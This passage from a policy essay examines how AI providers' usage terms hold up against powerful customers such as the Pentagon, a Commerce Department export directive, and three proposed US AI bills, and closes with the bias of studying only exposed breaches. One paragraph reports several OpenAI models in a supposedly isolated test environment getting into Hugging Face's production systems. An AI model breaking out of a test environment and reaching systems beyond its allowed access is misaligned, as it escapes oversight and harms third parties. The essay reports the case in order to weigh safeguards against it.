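In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had more to lose than its licensee, the reverse of what the usual theory of deterrence assumes. Anthropic could at most have withdrawn a product that the Pentagon said it could replace. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company estimated that the full designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the government's action.

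A licensee this powerful can change licence terms across the whole market. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, so a supplier that wanted the Pentagon's business had to accept the clause or contest it. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei privately dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

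None of the other sectors offers a good parallel. A pharmacy chain, for example, can lobby its regulator but cannot blacklist it. The lesson for AI is that a provider's terms are weakest against the customers who could do the most damage by ignoring them. Large private customers may have a milder form of the same power, though this is an inference. A cloud company that brings a provider thousands of clients could privately press for looser terms.

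### Replacing contracts with law

The Pentagon thought Anthropic's terms were too restrictive, but other critics think such terms are too weak to control anything important and want law to replace them. Unlike a contract, a law binds people who never agreed to it, whichever AI provider they use. It can also bind the government, so Congress could decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, taking the decision away from both Anthropic and Hegseth.

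Statutes also have gaps, such as the ones that sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs found. A legal order can be much blunter than a usage policy, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The apparent reason was concern about cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

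The directive applied to users based on their nationality, whatever they were doing, so a Canadian hospital fixing its own security lost access along with any foreign hacker. The directive also required information that Anthropic did not have readily available. A provider that checks little at sign-up will struggle to apply any rule about nationality, so better vetting might have allowed a narrower shutdown.

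Commerce authorised release to some trusted partners, judging by the title of a Mayer Brown legal update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. In November Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, for general use, so the directive has not kept the company's latest technology from the public. Commerce may have withdrawn the requirement, or Anthropic may have obtained the licences it needed. The difference matters to foreign customers because a government can usually revoke a licence it has granted.

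### What Congress has proposed

Congress is considering a more systematic approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's planned pause on chatbot toys could go ahead.

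| Proposal | What sets it apart | Gap it might narrow |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards | Supervision of providers, through evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Coverage, for models that nobody outside the company now has to approve |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Supervision and penalties |

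The last column is inference, and much would depend on the final wording. A case from July 2026 helps to test it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI thought was isolated, got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. An approval rule for public releases would not have prevented this, because it happened during a test. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the isolation, and liability to third parties would have given the company another reason to check it.

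All three proposals deal mainly with the companies that develop models, so they would supervise the licensor and leave most licensees unsupervised. A regulator could approve a model as safe for the public, and a toymaker could then put it in a toy bear for three-year-olds. The proposals' main measures would not require a provider to find out who its customers are or to trace resold access. Liability might lead a provider to do both, but perhaps only to prevent harm that its model causes unprompted, and not harm that a user intends, such as fraud using a scam letter the model wrote on request.

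Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. Until then, most limits on how AI is used will have to come from providers' own terms, and this will probably remain true afterwards for ordinary products that no regulator considers dangerous.

### The cases nobody hears about

The comparison is also weak because most of the cases come from failures that somebody exposed. Reporters wrote about the sheriff who uploaded his car insurance policy in place of a warrant, but they had no reason to write about an officer who uploaded a valid one. Licensees that comply leave little record, so the known cases cannot show how common breaches are.

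Studying only failures also makes it hard to judge remedies. The mobile carriers had flow-down clauses and still lost control of their data, but other companies may use the same clauses without trouble. The failures can show that a remedy was insufficient in those cases, but not how many other failures it prevented.

The share of breaches that investigators expose also varies by sector. Suppose two sectors each have 10,000 licensees, 300 of whom are breaking their terms. If investigators expose one breach in ten in the first sector and one in a hundred in the second, the public will hear of 30 cases in the first and 3 in the second. The first sector will look ten times worse, though breaches are equally common in both.

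The available evidence may make AI companies look better than they are. The Justice Department could draw on CVS's internal messages and staffing records, whereas outsiders know about AI deployers mainly from what providers choose to publish and from products that anyone can buy and test. Lawful use of a gap is even harder to count than a breach, because nobody has to report it and often nobody investigates.

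A few of the AI studies avoid the worst of this problem by starting from a whole group rather than a scandal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, searched for shadow services starting with the code from two whole conferences. By contrast, Rodriguez and colleagues searched for chatbots that were likely to break OpenAI's rules, and the Security Industry Authority deliberately chose the training centres it inspected. The failure rates from these last two are useful for finding offenders but should not be compared across sectors.

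A fair comparison would start with a random sample of licensees in each sector, including those with no complaints against them. Auditors would examine all of them equally closely, using the same definition of a breach. They would record gaps, breaches and impostors separately, and count the honest customers whom licensees had wrongly refused. They would need to audit about 435 licensees per sector to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a breach rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent at the usual significance level.

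AI providers could also test some remedies directly, and more easily than most other licensors. A provider could ask a random half of its new low-risk customers to describe their product and its audience, let the other half sign up as usual, and audit samples of both groups six months later. If the two groups broke the rules equally often, the extra questions would be adding work without reducing violations.
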